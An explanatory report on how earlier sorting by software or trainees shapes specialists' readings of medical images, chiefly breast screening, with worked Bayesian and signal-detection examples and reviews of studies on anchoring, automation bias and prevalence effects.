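# How earlier sorting by software or junior staff affects an expert's reading of a medical image

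## How medical images are checked in stages

Medical images often go through several checks before a doctor signs the result. Software may score an X-ray, or a trainee may draft a report on it, before a senior specialist reads it. Hospitals and screening programmes work this way because specialists are scarce and because a second look catches some of what the first one missed. As a result, the specialist seldom sees an image that hasn't already been sorted, marked or judged. In this report, the *first stage* is the person or software that does this earlier work, and the *final reader* is the expert who reads the image afterwards and whose reading decides the result. Breast screening is the easiest place to see how far the first stage changes the final reader's judgement and whether the change helps patients, because programmes record each reader's decision and can later check it against the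 cancers that were found.

### One mammogram

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a large randomised trial called MASAI, which included women screened in Malmö, in southern Sweden. Each woman had a mammogram with two X-ray views of each breast. For half of the women, software named Transpara analysed the examination and scored it from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations receive each score, so a 10 places a woman in the most suspicious tenth but does not mean that she probably has cancer. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went into a worklist for reading by one radiologist, and those scored 10 went into a separate list for reading by two. The radiologists could see the score both in the worklist and on the image monitor.

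In the Swedish trial, if a woman's mammogram scored 10, the first radiologist read the images without the software's marks, then switched on the marks over suspicious spots and decided whether to *recall* her for further tests. The second radiologist read the same images with the first one's assessment in view. Before the final decision, a doubtful case could go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists looked again and decided together. The worklist labelled the top 1% of scores "10H", and readers had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) summarises the finished trial, which met its main test. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was noninferior to the rate under the ordinary Swedish routine.

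In *double reading*, two readers judge the same examination one after the other. In the Malmö region, the second reader normally sees what the first one decided. England also requires two readers, and its national guidance, *Breast screening* (updated in March 2024), describes an optional setting that hides the first decision from the second reader. This is called *blinded second reading*, although paperwork on the desk can still reveal the first decision. Because these differences matter, *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) sorts the evidence by the version of double reading used.

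When two readers disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a small group settles it. Local rules vary. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres, one of which arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. Under both rules, the arbitrator can cancel an unnecessary recall but never sees a cancer that both readers passed as normal, so arbitration can't catch a cancer that the second reader missed because of the first reader's influence.

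### A thousand mammograms

The usual measures of a reader's performance are easiest to learn from counts. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) give the following counts for 1,000 screened women, seven of whom have breast cancer.

| | Single reading | Double reading, with consensus or arbitration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancer, recalled (true positive) | 5 | 6 |
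| Cancer, not recalled (false negative) | 2 | 1 |
| No cancer, recalled (false positive) | 50 | 40 |
| No cancer, not recalled (true negative) | 943 | 953 |

*Prevalence* is the share of images in a list that truly show the disease, here 0.7%. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls abnormal, which is 75% for single reading and 83% for double reading. (Five out of seven is 71%, not 75%, because the guideline rounds to whole women.) *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal, which is 95% for single reading and 96% for double reading. The recall rate counts everyone called back, which is 55 women in the left column and 46 in the right. Fifty of those 55 do not have cancer, because when a disease is rare, even a small error rate among healthy women produces most of the recalls.

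The counts are more useful for illustrating the terms than as evidence about double reading. They come from three studies of film mammography, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital images. The same guideline also pools four studies that counted recalls directly. In those studies, double reading led to about five *more* recalls per 1,000 women, though the margin of error includes no difference. Whether a second reader reduces false alarms depends a good deal on what happens when the two readers disagree.

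Every row of the table depends on the reader's *threshold*, the amount of suspicion above which she calls an image abnormal. If she lowers it, she may catch one of the two cancers that single reading missed, but she will also recall more healthy women. Raising it reduces both numbers. A rise in detected cancers is therefore not enough to show that a reader has become better at seeing them, because she may only have become more willing to recall women. Arbitration shifts the balance towards fewer recalls. With human readers at the two London centres, it raised specificity from 91.3% to 96.5% but reduced sensitivity.

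### Three other chains

In a hospital, a trainee radiologist looks at a scan or X-ray and writes a draft report. A consultant (the British term for a fully qualified senior specialist) then opens the draft alongside the images, corrects it and signs it. Alexander, Yazdanie and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Illusions in Radiology*, describe a typical correction. Where two structures overlap on an X-ray, a viewer can see a dark line at the border that isn't there, known as a Mach band. Trainees sometimes report this line as a fracture until a senior colleague corrects them. The consultant may well have read "fracture" in the draft before looking at the bone. In English breast screening, by contrast, trainees can enter their readings in the system, but the program that works out the overall result leaves those readings out.

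In heart ultrasound, the cardiologist starts from a measurement made at an earlier stage. A sonographer, the technician who specialises in ultrasound, traces the inner wall of the left ventricle. The tracing is used to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the chamber that each beat pumps out. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this process with the ordinary reporting software. The cardiologist could see the whole study, usually 60 to 120 short videos, with one tracing already in place, and could drag the line to change the result. A cardiologist working this way adjusts an existing number and can stop at any point between the first figure and the one she would have reached alone.

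A cervical smear may go through two stages before it reaches a doctor. In laboratories that use automated imaging, a machine scans the slide and picks out the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. A technician examines those fields and, if something looks wrong, marks the cells and passes the slide to a pathologist for diagnosis. Slides that the technician finds normal mostly go no further, apart from quality checks, so pathologists largely read slides that someone has already found suspicious.

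### Two routes of influence

The first stage can affect the final reader's judgement by changing the mix of cases the reader sees or by showing the reader its verdict. These two effects need to be considered separately because they call for different remedies.

Sorting concentrates disease in the *flagged list*, the images marked as suspicious, and leaves less of it in the *cleared list*, those marked as probably normal. In earlier studies of the software version that MASAI used, examinations with a score of 10 contained 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of those found between screening rounds. Among the thousand women in the table, roughly five or six of the seven cancers would be in the 100 flagged examinations, and one or two would be in the other 900.

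Earlier sorting can affect an expert's reading even if she never sees a score. The cases she has already read, or her beliefs about the list, may change how long she looks at an image and how readily she calls something abnormal. The resulting change in hits, misses and false alarms is called the *prevalence effect*. Alexander and colleagues summarise its best-known form: readers miss more disease when disease is rare.

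A visible verdict applies to one image at a time. It may be a written opinion, a score, a ring around a spot, a tracing, or a place near the top of the queue. The absence of a mark can also be a verdict. MASAI's software provided marks only for images that scored 8 or above, so a radiologist who opened an unmarked image with a score of 3 already knew that the software had found little in it.

Designers of a screening programme can choose when human readers first see the software's result. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, neither the two ordinary readers nor the arbitrator could see it. If they decided against recall but the software had recommended it, the case went to an extra panel of senior readers, who saw the regions the software had marked. In *AI software as a third reader in breast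 cancer screening*, the result was also hidden during the first two readings, but it was available at the consensus meeting. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used the software as the first reader and let the second reader see its decision.

Earlier sorting can influence an expert through the verdict shown with an image and through the proportion of disease in the images passed on. In daily work, the two usually occur together. A MASAI radiologist who opened the double-reading list knew that every examination in it had scored 10. If she recalled patients more readily from that list, the reason might have been the score, the run of cancers she had just seen, or both. The same was true of GEMINI's extra panel, which saw only cases that people had cleared and software had flagged. An experimenter can separate the two influences by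 changing the proportion of disease without showing a verdict, or by showing different verdicts on the same set of images.

### Anchoring, automation bias and alliterative error

Radiologists have several names for following an earlier judgement too closely, and use them inconsistently. *Anchoring*, broadly defined, is staying too close to the first judgement a radiologist encounters, whoever or whatever made it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a radiologist who fixes on an early impression while reporting and discounts whatever conflicts with it. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, the anchor is often an old report by the same radiologist or another.

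*Automation bias* means favouring a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence, including when the machine is wrong. In *Let us talk about mistakes*, Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024) advise readers to form their own impression before they look at the computer's findings. MASAI followed roughly this order with its marks, but not with its scores.

An *alliterative error* occurs when a reader learns of an earlier human reader's opinion and repeats a mistake in it. Some writers call this satisfaction of report or prior report bias, according to *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, a short case report, describes a round structure that was plainly visible on three successive chest X-rays and that radiologists apparently dismissed each time. The report treats the first dismissal as a simple error of judgement and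 the next two as more likely alliterative. The case can't support a much firmer conclusion, because a shadow that misled one radiologist could mislead the next without any influence from the old report.

More than one of these terms can apply to the same mistake. Suppose a cardiologist accepts a tracing that puts the ejection fraction ten points too high. This is anchoring, and it is also automation bias if software drew the tracing, or alliterative error if a sonographer did. But a radiologist who correctly suspects cancer, then drops the suspicion after seeing a reassuring software score, shows automation bias and little anchoring, because the score came after the radiologist's own judgement.

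### When influence is a bias

A final reader may be right to change their opinion after seeing the first stage's verdict, because that verdict is part of the evidence and should be weighted by how often such verdicts are right. Its influence is a bias when it makes the reader's decisions worse than the available evidence warrants. A reader can therefore err by ignoring a reliable first stage as well as by deferring to a poor one.

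Information about the patient can help or mislead the person reading the image. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which a relevant clinical history raised accuracy from 16% to 72% among trainees and from 38% to 84% among experienced radiologists. The low scores without a history suggest that the cases were hard, so the gain in routine work is probably much smaller. They also describe an experiment with dental X-rays in which experienced dentists tended to mistake a Mach band for a broken root only when the image came with a history of injury, such as a blow during sport. A blow does make a fracture more likely, so some shift towards diagnosing one was reasonable, and any bias lay in the size of the shift.

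Agreement with the first stage is similarly ambiguous. A consultant who signs 95 of 100 drafts unchanged may be deferring to the trainee, or may have a good trainee. He et al. found that cardiologists' final ejection fractions were closer to the figure from the first tracing than to the figure from an earlier, separate reading of the same scan, which they call an anchoring effect. The cardiologists clearly stayed close to the first tracing, but it is harder to tell from this comparison whether they stayed too close. An edited tracing keeps the first one's choice of video and heartbeat, so it would probably match the first better than a fresh measurement would, even if the cardiologist had corrected every fault she could see.

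*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a case from cancer follow-up. A radiologist read nine examinations in date order, measured two liver lesions, and concluded that the disease was stable. A side-by-side comparison of the second and eighth examinations showed that one of the measured lesions had clearly progressed. These images were already available to the radiologist, so the evidence supported a better decision.

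Most single cases don't clearly show whether the first opinion biased the expert. A cancer can look normal to the software, the trainee and the consultant alike, so a consultant who calls the image normal may have made a reasonable decision, even though it was wrong. To detect bias, researchers need many images whose true diagnosis they know from biopsy or later follow-up, and readings of those images with and without the first opinion. They then have to compare the number of cases in which a wrong first opinion led readers into an error with the number in which a correct one prevented an error.

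## What a first sort tells the reader, and when it is counted twice

Arithmetic partly determines how far a final reader should change her mind after a first sort. An invented example, in which we already know who has cancer, can show this.

### Ten thousand mammograms, sorted

Suppose that 10,000 women have a mammogram and 60 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%. Before anyone reads the examinations, software flags 1,000 of them, including 51 of the cancers. The other nine cancers are among the 9,000 examinations that the software clears. Prevalence is now 5.1% in the flagged list and 0.1% in the cleared list, so a flagged examination is about fifty times as likely to show cancer as a cleared one.

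Real software can concentrate cancers at least this strongly. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* summarises an American study of 3,468 screening examinations, in which the 2% with the highest scores held half of the 20 cancers that screening had found. That is roughly ten cancers in 70 examinations, or one in seven. (Ten cancers is a small number, so the true concentration could be a good deal higher or lower.)

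Bayes' rule gives the same answers as counting, and it also works when counts aren't available. It is simplest to use with odds. Before the sort, the odds of cancer are 60 to 9,940, or about 1 to 166. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how often it occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. The software flags 85% of the women with cancer (51 of 60) and 9.5% of the women without (949 of 9,940), so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 8.9. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1 to 18.6, which matches the 51 women with cancer and 949 without on the flagged list. The software clears 15% of women with cancer and 90.5% of women without, so being cleared has a likelihood ratio of about 0.17 and lowers the odds to 1 to 999.

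### A threshold on a scale of suspicion

The usual tool for deciding what the final reader should do with the new odds is *signal detection theory*, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s. *Beyond detection rate*, a short primer, explains that the theory places all the evidence from one image on a single scale, here the reader's suspicion. Most healthy images arouse little suspicion, but some arouse a lot because harmless tissue happens to overlap in a way that looks abnormal. Most cancers arouse more, though some look harmless. When the healthy images and the cancers are drawn as two bell curves, the curves overlap, so any threshold leaves some cancers below it (misses) and some healthy images above it (false alarms).

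The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reader can tell diseased from healthy images, wherever she puts her threshold. At a d′ of 0 she is guessing. At a d′ of 2, with her threshold halfway between the peaks, she catches 84% of cancers and calls 16% of healthy images abnormal. The European guideline's figures for a single reader, 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity, correspond to a d′ of about 2.3, so an invented reader with a d′ of 2 is plausible, if slightly weak.

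The best place for the threshold depends on what each mistake costs and how common the disease is. Recalling a woman makes sense when her chance of having cancer, times the cost of a miss, exceeds her chance of being healthy, times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns that condition into a minimum likelihood ratio that the image itself must supply:

*best threshold = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)*

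Here *p* is the prevalence in the list, and each cost is the loss compared with a correct decision for the same woman. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the formula in this form. Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms (another invented number). The reader should then recall any woman whose chance of cancer, given all the evidence, is above about 1%.

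### Two lists, two thresholds

In the cleared list, the odds against cancer are 999 to 1. Divided by 100, they give a threshold of 9.99, so the reader should recall a woman only if her image is about ten times as typical of cancer as of health. To find that point on the scale of suspicion, put the peak of the healthy curve at 0 and the peak of the cancer curve at 2. The threshold then lies at d′/2 plus the natural logarithm of 9.99 divided by d′, which is 2.15. This is slightly beyond the peak of the cancer curve, so more than half of the cancers fall below it. The same steps for all three lists give these results:

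| | Unsorted list | Flagged list | Cleared list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examinations | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cancers | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Best threshold (likelihood ratio) | 1.66 | 0.19 | 9.99 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 97% | 44% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 44% | 2% |
| Cancers found | 46 | 49 | 4 |
| Cancers missed | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1,046 | 414 | 142 |

The reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy images is the same in every column. She misses 23% of cancers in the unsorted list and 56% in the cleared list only because she requires stronger evidence in the cleared list. If she used the same threshold for both, she would find seven cancers in the cleared list instead of four, but she would also recall about 800 more healthy women. That is about 270 false alarms for each extra cancer, above the agreed limit of 100, so she is right to be stricter.

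On the flagged list, by contrast, her relaxed threshold lets her find about ten cancers that she would have missed with the old one, with about 30 false alarms for each. Over both lists, she finds 53 cancers instead of 46 and recalls 556 healthy women instead of 1,046. So a reader who misses most of the cancers in the cleared list can be part of a system that misses half as many overall. If she kept her old threshold for both lists, her totals would be exactly the same as for the unsorted list, and the sort would only have changed the order in which she read.

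Experimenters often test readers on sets with far more disease than a clinic would see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set in which half the women had cancer. By the formula, if a miss still counts as much as 100 false alarms, our reader would do best at that prevalence to recall about 90% of the healthy women.

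### Why a service may still say no

A screening service could accept every step of this and still refuse to let a reader miss five cancers out of nine.

It might dispute the assumption that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses 162 for American screening. With 162, the reader's best sensitivity in the cleared list rises from 44% to about 54%, and her false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%. To bring her back to 77%, the service would have to treat a miss as being as bad as about 600 false alarms. Earlier researchers inferred the 162 from the decisions of American radiologists, by assuming that experienced radiologists already put their threshold in the best place. They didn't ask women what they would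 accept. The figure therefore describes existing habits, and we can't use it to judge whether those habits are right. Fan and colleagues also decline to apply it to Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women and two of them usually read each examination.

Sorting also makes some women worse off. Before the sort, each of the nine women with cancer in the cleared list had a 77% chance that the reader would catch it. Afterwards, each has a 44% chance, while the women whose cancers the software flagged benefit. The formula adds up harms across all the women, regardless of who bears them. A service that has promised every woman the same standard of reading has a different aim, and I don't think that aim is irrational.

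I think the third reason is the most practical. The strict threshold is right only while the software works as it did when it was measured. Suppose it deteriorates after a hospital changes its X-ray machines, and clears 18 cancers instead of nine. The reader is then the only check on it, but if she still trusts the old figure, she will miss ten of the 18.

Reading the cleared list can be worthwhile even though it yields so little. In the example, it finds four cancers for 142 false alarms, or about 36 false alarms per cancer. That is well worth doing if missing a cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms, though this leaves out the labour of 9,000 readings. Fan and colleagues re-analysed a Norwegian study that gives a similar figure. The study simulated using software to remove half of the examinations before anyone read them. Recalls fell from 3.2% to 2.1% and detected cancers from 0.61%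 to 0.58%, or roughly 36 avoided false alarms for each lost cancer, though the rounding in those percentages makes this figure very approximate. Fan and colleagues could not conclude that the software improved screening overall. They also note that such simulations assume radiologists read the remaining images exactly as they did before. The threshold formula gives good reason to doubt this, because removing mostly healthy images raises the prevalence in what is left.

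### Human monitors behind an automatic detector

Engineers studied this arrangement long before anyone built it for mammograms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) considered flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an alarm alerts a person who then checks the data and decides. They modelled the person and the alarm as two detectors watching "partially correlated noisy channels". Alarms were usually set to give the best balance of hits and false alarms on their own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best joint performance, because how people monitor depends on the alarm's output.

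Designers of mammography software face the same choice when they decide how many examinations to clear. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied an open-source risk model, Mirai, to 114,229 screening mammograms from one American centre. The cut-off that best balanced the software's own sensitivity and specificity would have cleared 75% of the examinations, including 223 with cancer. They then chose a lower cut-off by also counting what the radiologists had found and missed. It would have cleared 36%, including 49 with cancer, 30 of which the radiologists had caught. They calculate that this would not reduce the total number of cancers found, but only if radiologists, with fewer images to read, found 30% of the cancers they used to miss among the remaining examinations. They say this 30% is hypothetical.

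Meyer and Kuchar show that a person using an alarm should have two thresholds, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one when there is none. The ratio between them depends only on how good the alarm is, not on her own skill or how bad each kind of error is. In the invented example, her threshold in the cleared list should be 54 times her threshold in the flagged list, whether a miss is 100 or 600 times as bad as a false alarm. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) derives the two thresholds the same way, by replacing the overall frequency of a signal with its frequency after an alarm or after no alarm.

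To approximate the best d′ the pair can reach together, Meyer and Kuchar square the two separate values, add them, subtract 0.3 times their product, and take the square root. The invented software has a d′ of about 2.3 and the reader has 2, so together they could reach about 2.8, which agrees with the totals above. The gain shrinks quickly when one partner is much weaker. A person with a d′ of 1 and an alarm with a d′ of 0.5 reach only about 1.08.

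A reader can also easily lose the gain by trusting the alarm too much or too little. A service that recalled every woman in our flagged list and nobody in the cleared list would miss nine cancers and raise 949 false alarms, fewer of each than the unaided reader. The reader would therefore do worse than the software alone if she ignored it, though she could do worse than she would unaided if she deferred to much poorer software. In the laboratory studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people mostly moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and they also gave some weight to worthless alarms.

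All these calculations assume that the alarm and the person make their mistakes independently. Meyer and Kuchar admit that this assumption will often fail, in which case the gains are smaller than they calculate. The assumption is especially doubtful in medical imaging, because the first stage and the final reader use the same image.

### The same spot, counted twice

Suppose the reader opens a flagged examination and notices a small dense spot of a kind that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without. The odds of cancer started at 1 to 166. Multiplying them by 8.9 for the flag and by 10 for the spot gives about 1 to 1.9, a probability of 35%.

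She can multiply the two ratios only if the readings are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the true diagnosis, knowing one reader's errors doesn't help predict the other's. For instance, among healthy women, those with a harmless spot that fools her must be no more likely than the rest to be flagged. The two readers can still agree often. Good readers will agree about most cancers because the cancers are there, and the condition concerns only the agreement that the disease does not explain.

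Now suppose the software flagged the examination because of that same spot. Among images with this spot, the flag is equally common in women with and without cancer, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 once she has seen the spot and adds no information. The odds of cancer are 1 to 166 times 10, a probability of about 6%, not the 35% she would get by counting the spot twice.

Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. If half of the flag's weight is already contained in what she saw (half on a logarithmic scale, for simplicity), the flag's ratio shrinks from 8.9 to about 3 and the probability is 15%. She can't tell from a bare flag how much it overlaps with what she saw. A mark on the image helps, because she can see whether it lies on the spot that worried her or somewhere else. The same problem arises when a person does the first sort. A trainee may report a fracture because of the dark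 line of a Mach band, which is an optical illusion. If the consultant sees the same line, their agreement can look like two independent opinions even though both rest on the same illusion.

The mistake does not always change what happens to the patient. Both 6% and 35% are above the 1% at which our reader recalls a woman. It matters when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the software has flagged a skin fold, and the reader knows that such folds are only 1.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. The fold alone gives a probability of 0.9% and no recall. Counting the flag as separate evidence raises this to about 7%, and a healthy woman will probably be called back for tests. When two pieces of evidence are independent, though, they can be worth more together than either suggests alone. If a further step required a 20% chance of cancer, neither the flag alone (5%) nor the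 spot alone (6%) would justify it, but the two together (35%) would if they were truly independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a rare disease to make the same point.

Their paper builds a general theory of double counting. The person and the software each draw part of a common pool of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the software's information that the person already has. They assume that the person ignores this overlap. With little overlap, the software's advice still helps. With a moderate amount, advice from weak software makes the person's decisions worse, but advice from strong software can still help. With a lot of overlap, it is always better to let one of the two decide alone. More information could never hurt a perfectly rational reader, so all of the harm comes from the double counting. The paper gives no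 estimate of the overlap in mammography, and its more pessimistic conclusions depend on readers never learning to allow for it.

The best test of whether radiologists count evidence twice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions on chest X-rays, sometimes with software's probabilities in view. Some radiologists judged the same X-rays with and without the software, and the researchers fitted a simple model to those paired estimates. In the model, the log of a radiologist's final odds is *d* times the log odds from her own reading plus *b* times the log of the software's likelihood ratio. (This *d* is unrelated to d′.) A rational reader would have both weights at 1. The researchers fitted one version in which radiologists correct the software's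 ratio for what they already know, and another in which they treat it as wholly separate evidence. The version without the correction fitted much better, with *d* at 0.88 and *b* at only 0.26.

So the radiologists made two mistakes that partly offset each other. They treated the software's flag as independent evidence, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also finds that its participants give such advice too little weight. In our example, a weight of 0.26 reduces the flag's ratio from 8.9 to about 1.8. That is far too low if the flag rests on something the reader hasn't seen, and still too high if it rests on the spot in front of her. A general instruction to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would correct one of these errors but worsen the other.

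Double counting can even move a reader's estimate in the wrong direction. When the software gave a probability between 20% and 60%, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas a rational reader would have lowered them. A probability in this range may be higher than the condition's usual frequency, and so look like evidence for disease. But it may also be lower than the software would be expected to give for an X-ray that already worries the radiologist, which makes it evidence against disease. Giving the software's advice too little weight could not produce this pattern without double counting. I would still be cautious about the exact weights, because the experiment used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the truth, individual radiologists varied, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

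### The cancers left in the cleared list

The invented example gave the reader a d′ of 2 in both lists, which is probably too high for the cleared list. A cancer usually ends up there because the software detected little sign of it, and the likely reasons (it is small, hidden by dense tissue, or not visible on the image at all) are also reasons a person might miss it. But a reader who can compare earlier images, or who knows that the woman has felt a lump, may find some of these cancers easy.

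In the data from Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists at one centre had read every mammogram before Mirai sorted them, so its results could not have influenced their readings. At the cut-off that cleared 75% of examinations, the radiologists had recalled 90% of the women with cancer in the flagged list (575 of 641) but only 63% of those in the cleared list (141 of 223). They had also recalled 12% of the healthy women in the flagged list and 7% of those in the cleared list. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.4 for the flagged list and 1.8 for the cleared list. The radiologists had some information that Mirai lacked, including three-dimensional images for some of the women, yet they and Mirai still tended to miss the same cancers.

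We can use the same counts to calculate how large an error comes from treating the two verdicts as independent. The last column below gives the product of the ratios, which assumes independence.

| Software | Radiologist | Women who had cancer | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | Recalled | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| Flagged | Not recalled | 0.26% | 0.42% |
| Cleared | Recalled | 2.4% | 2.6% |
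| Cleared | Not recalled | 0.10% | 0.05% |

When software and radiologist both flag a mammogram, cancer is somewhat less likely than multiplying the two pieces of evidence would suggest, but the bottom row of the table worries me more. When both passed a mammogram as normal, cancer was about twice as common as it would have been had their errors been independent. The rate was still only about one in a thousand, but the group was so large that it included 82 women with cancer, where independence would predict 38. Bernstein and colleagues counted a missed cancer only if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months, so the table may omit slow-growing cancers in women who were not recalled, and the true number missed by both could be higher.

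Cancers that are harder to detect also change the best threshold. If the d′ in our invented cleared list falls from 2 to 1.5, images seldom provide the tenfold evidence the reader needs, and her best sensitivity drops from 44% to 22%, or two cancers out of nine. A low detection rate in a real cleared list is therefore hard to interpret, because either subtle cancers or a stricter threshold would produce it. Fewer false alarms would normally suggest a stricter threshold, but the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' data raised fewer in the cleared list without knowing it existed.

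## How readers change when disease becomes more or less common in their list

The best-known form of the prevalence effect is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people are more likely to miss disease when it is rare. They usually raise fewer false alarms too. *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the effect as largely a stricter threshold for reporting disease, though people also tend to give up the search sooner. A radiologist reading cases that earlier sorting has cleared should show this effect, and one reading flagged cases should show the opposite. It is hard to measure how much either radiologist changes, because the proportion of disease in a list seldom changes without something else changing too.

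### 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 758 screening mammograms made at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women (379) received a diagnosis of breast cancer within two years, and the other half stayed healthy. Three breast radiologists read the set as a screening programme would. Two of them shared the first readings, and the third did all the second readings without seeing the first decision. If either reader flagged a mammogram, two of the three discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Nobody told them how common cancer was. Six weeks later they read all the mammograms again with the scores and marks of a commercial program, Lunit's Insight MMG, on the screen.

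The comparison came from the hospital's records of its radiologists' decisions about the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where well under 1% of women have cancer.

| | Original screening | Study readers alone | Study readers with software | Software alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | 232 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 6 | 124 | 53 | 15 |
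| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| d′ (calculated from the counts) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

(The paper's abstract says that the original readers correctly passed 323 healthy women. That is a misprint for the 373 in its results table, which matches the 98%. The software's column counts its flags, since it took part in no discussion.)

Without the software, the study readers recalled 75 more women with cancer than the original readers had, and 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how much cancer the set contained and lowered their thresholds for recall without meaning to. In the study set, where half the women had cancer, this shift produced fewer than two false alarms for each extra cancer detected. The same shift in ordinary screening, where 0.6% of women have cancer, would produce about 260.

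A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. If the original readers had lowered theirs enough to catch 81% of the cancers, they would have recalled about 6% of the healthy women, but the study readers recalled 33%. On the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the study readers' d′ was 1.3, compared with 2.4 for the original readers. Some of that gap may come from the assumption, because cancers probably vary more in appearance than healthy breasts do, but only an extreme difference in width would account for all of it.

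The gap also has more ordinary explanations. The study readers lacked the biopsy history and reported symptoms that the original readers had for each woman. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, so they could not easily dismiss a harmless shadow that had looked the same two years before. They were different people from the original readers, and there were only three of them, so one radiologist with a habitually low threshold could change the totals substantially. Two of the three had also co-written the paper. They did not know the proportion of cancers, but they are very unlikely to have expected the mix of cases seen in ordinary screening.

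The original readers had another small advantage, because their decisions affected which women were counted as having cancer. If they recalled a woman with a slow-growing cancer, she was diagnosed and entered the cancer group. If they passed her as normal, she could remain undiagnosed for two years and be counted as healthy, so a study reader's correct detection of the cancer would be recorded as a false alarm.

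Perhaps most importantly, the study readers' decisions affected no patients. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman in a clinic causes her a week of worry and perhaps a needle biopsy. In a test, the same decision has no such consequences, and missing a cancer looks bad. Readers may well call more images abnormal under test conditions whatever the prevalence, and the comparison with historical records cannot separate that tendency from the prevalence effect.

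In the original screening, at least one of the two readers flagged 17 healthy women, and the consensus discussion cancelled 11 of those flags. In the study, the readers flagged 126 healthy women and cancelled two of those flags in discussion. They also dismissed 11 women who had cancer. The same three people read the list and took part in the discussion, so whatever lowered their thresholds as readers probably affected them as arbitrators too. A programme that relies on arbitration to limit recalls from a flagged list should not assume that the arbitrators are unaffected.

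### The same readers with software

In the second session, with the software's output on screen, the three radiologists missed 39 cancers they had recalled in the first session and recalled 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Both changes brought their results closer to the software's. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so the software applied an ordinary screening threshold to a set in which half the cases were cancer.

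Of the 174 individual readings that changed, 168 went from positive to negative and six went the other way. The two radiologists who shared the first reading reversed 66 of their 321 positive decisions, and the second reader reversed 102 of 251. Of these 168 reversals, 111 were correct, and in the other 57 the radiologist dismissed a real cancer. Radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings, and nobody reread the set without software to measure how often these three would have done so. But inconsistency alone should produce changes in both directions.

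Nearly all the reversals were on mammograms that the radiologist had given a suspicion score of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The readers reversed 30% and 48% of their positive decisions at that score, but only seven of the 156 they had scored 4 or 5. They were also more likely to reverse decisions based on faint signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than those based on the bright specks of calcium that can mark an early cancer. The number of invasive cancers detected fell from 134 to 119 for those up to 15 mm across, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones.

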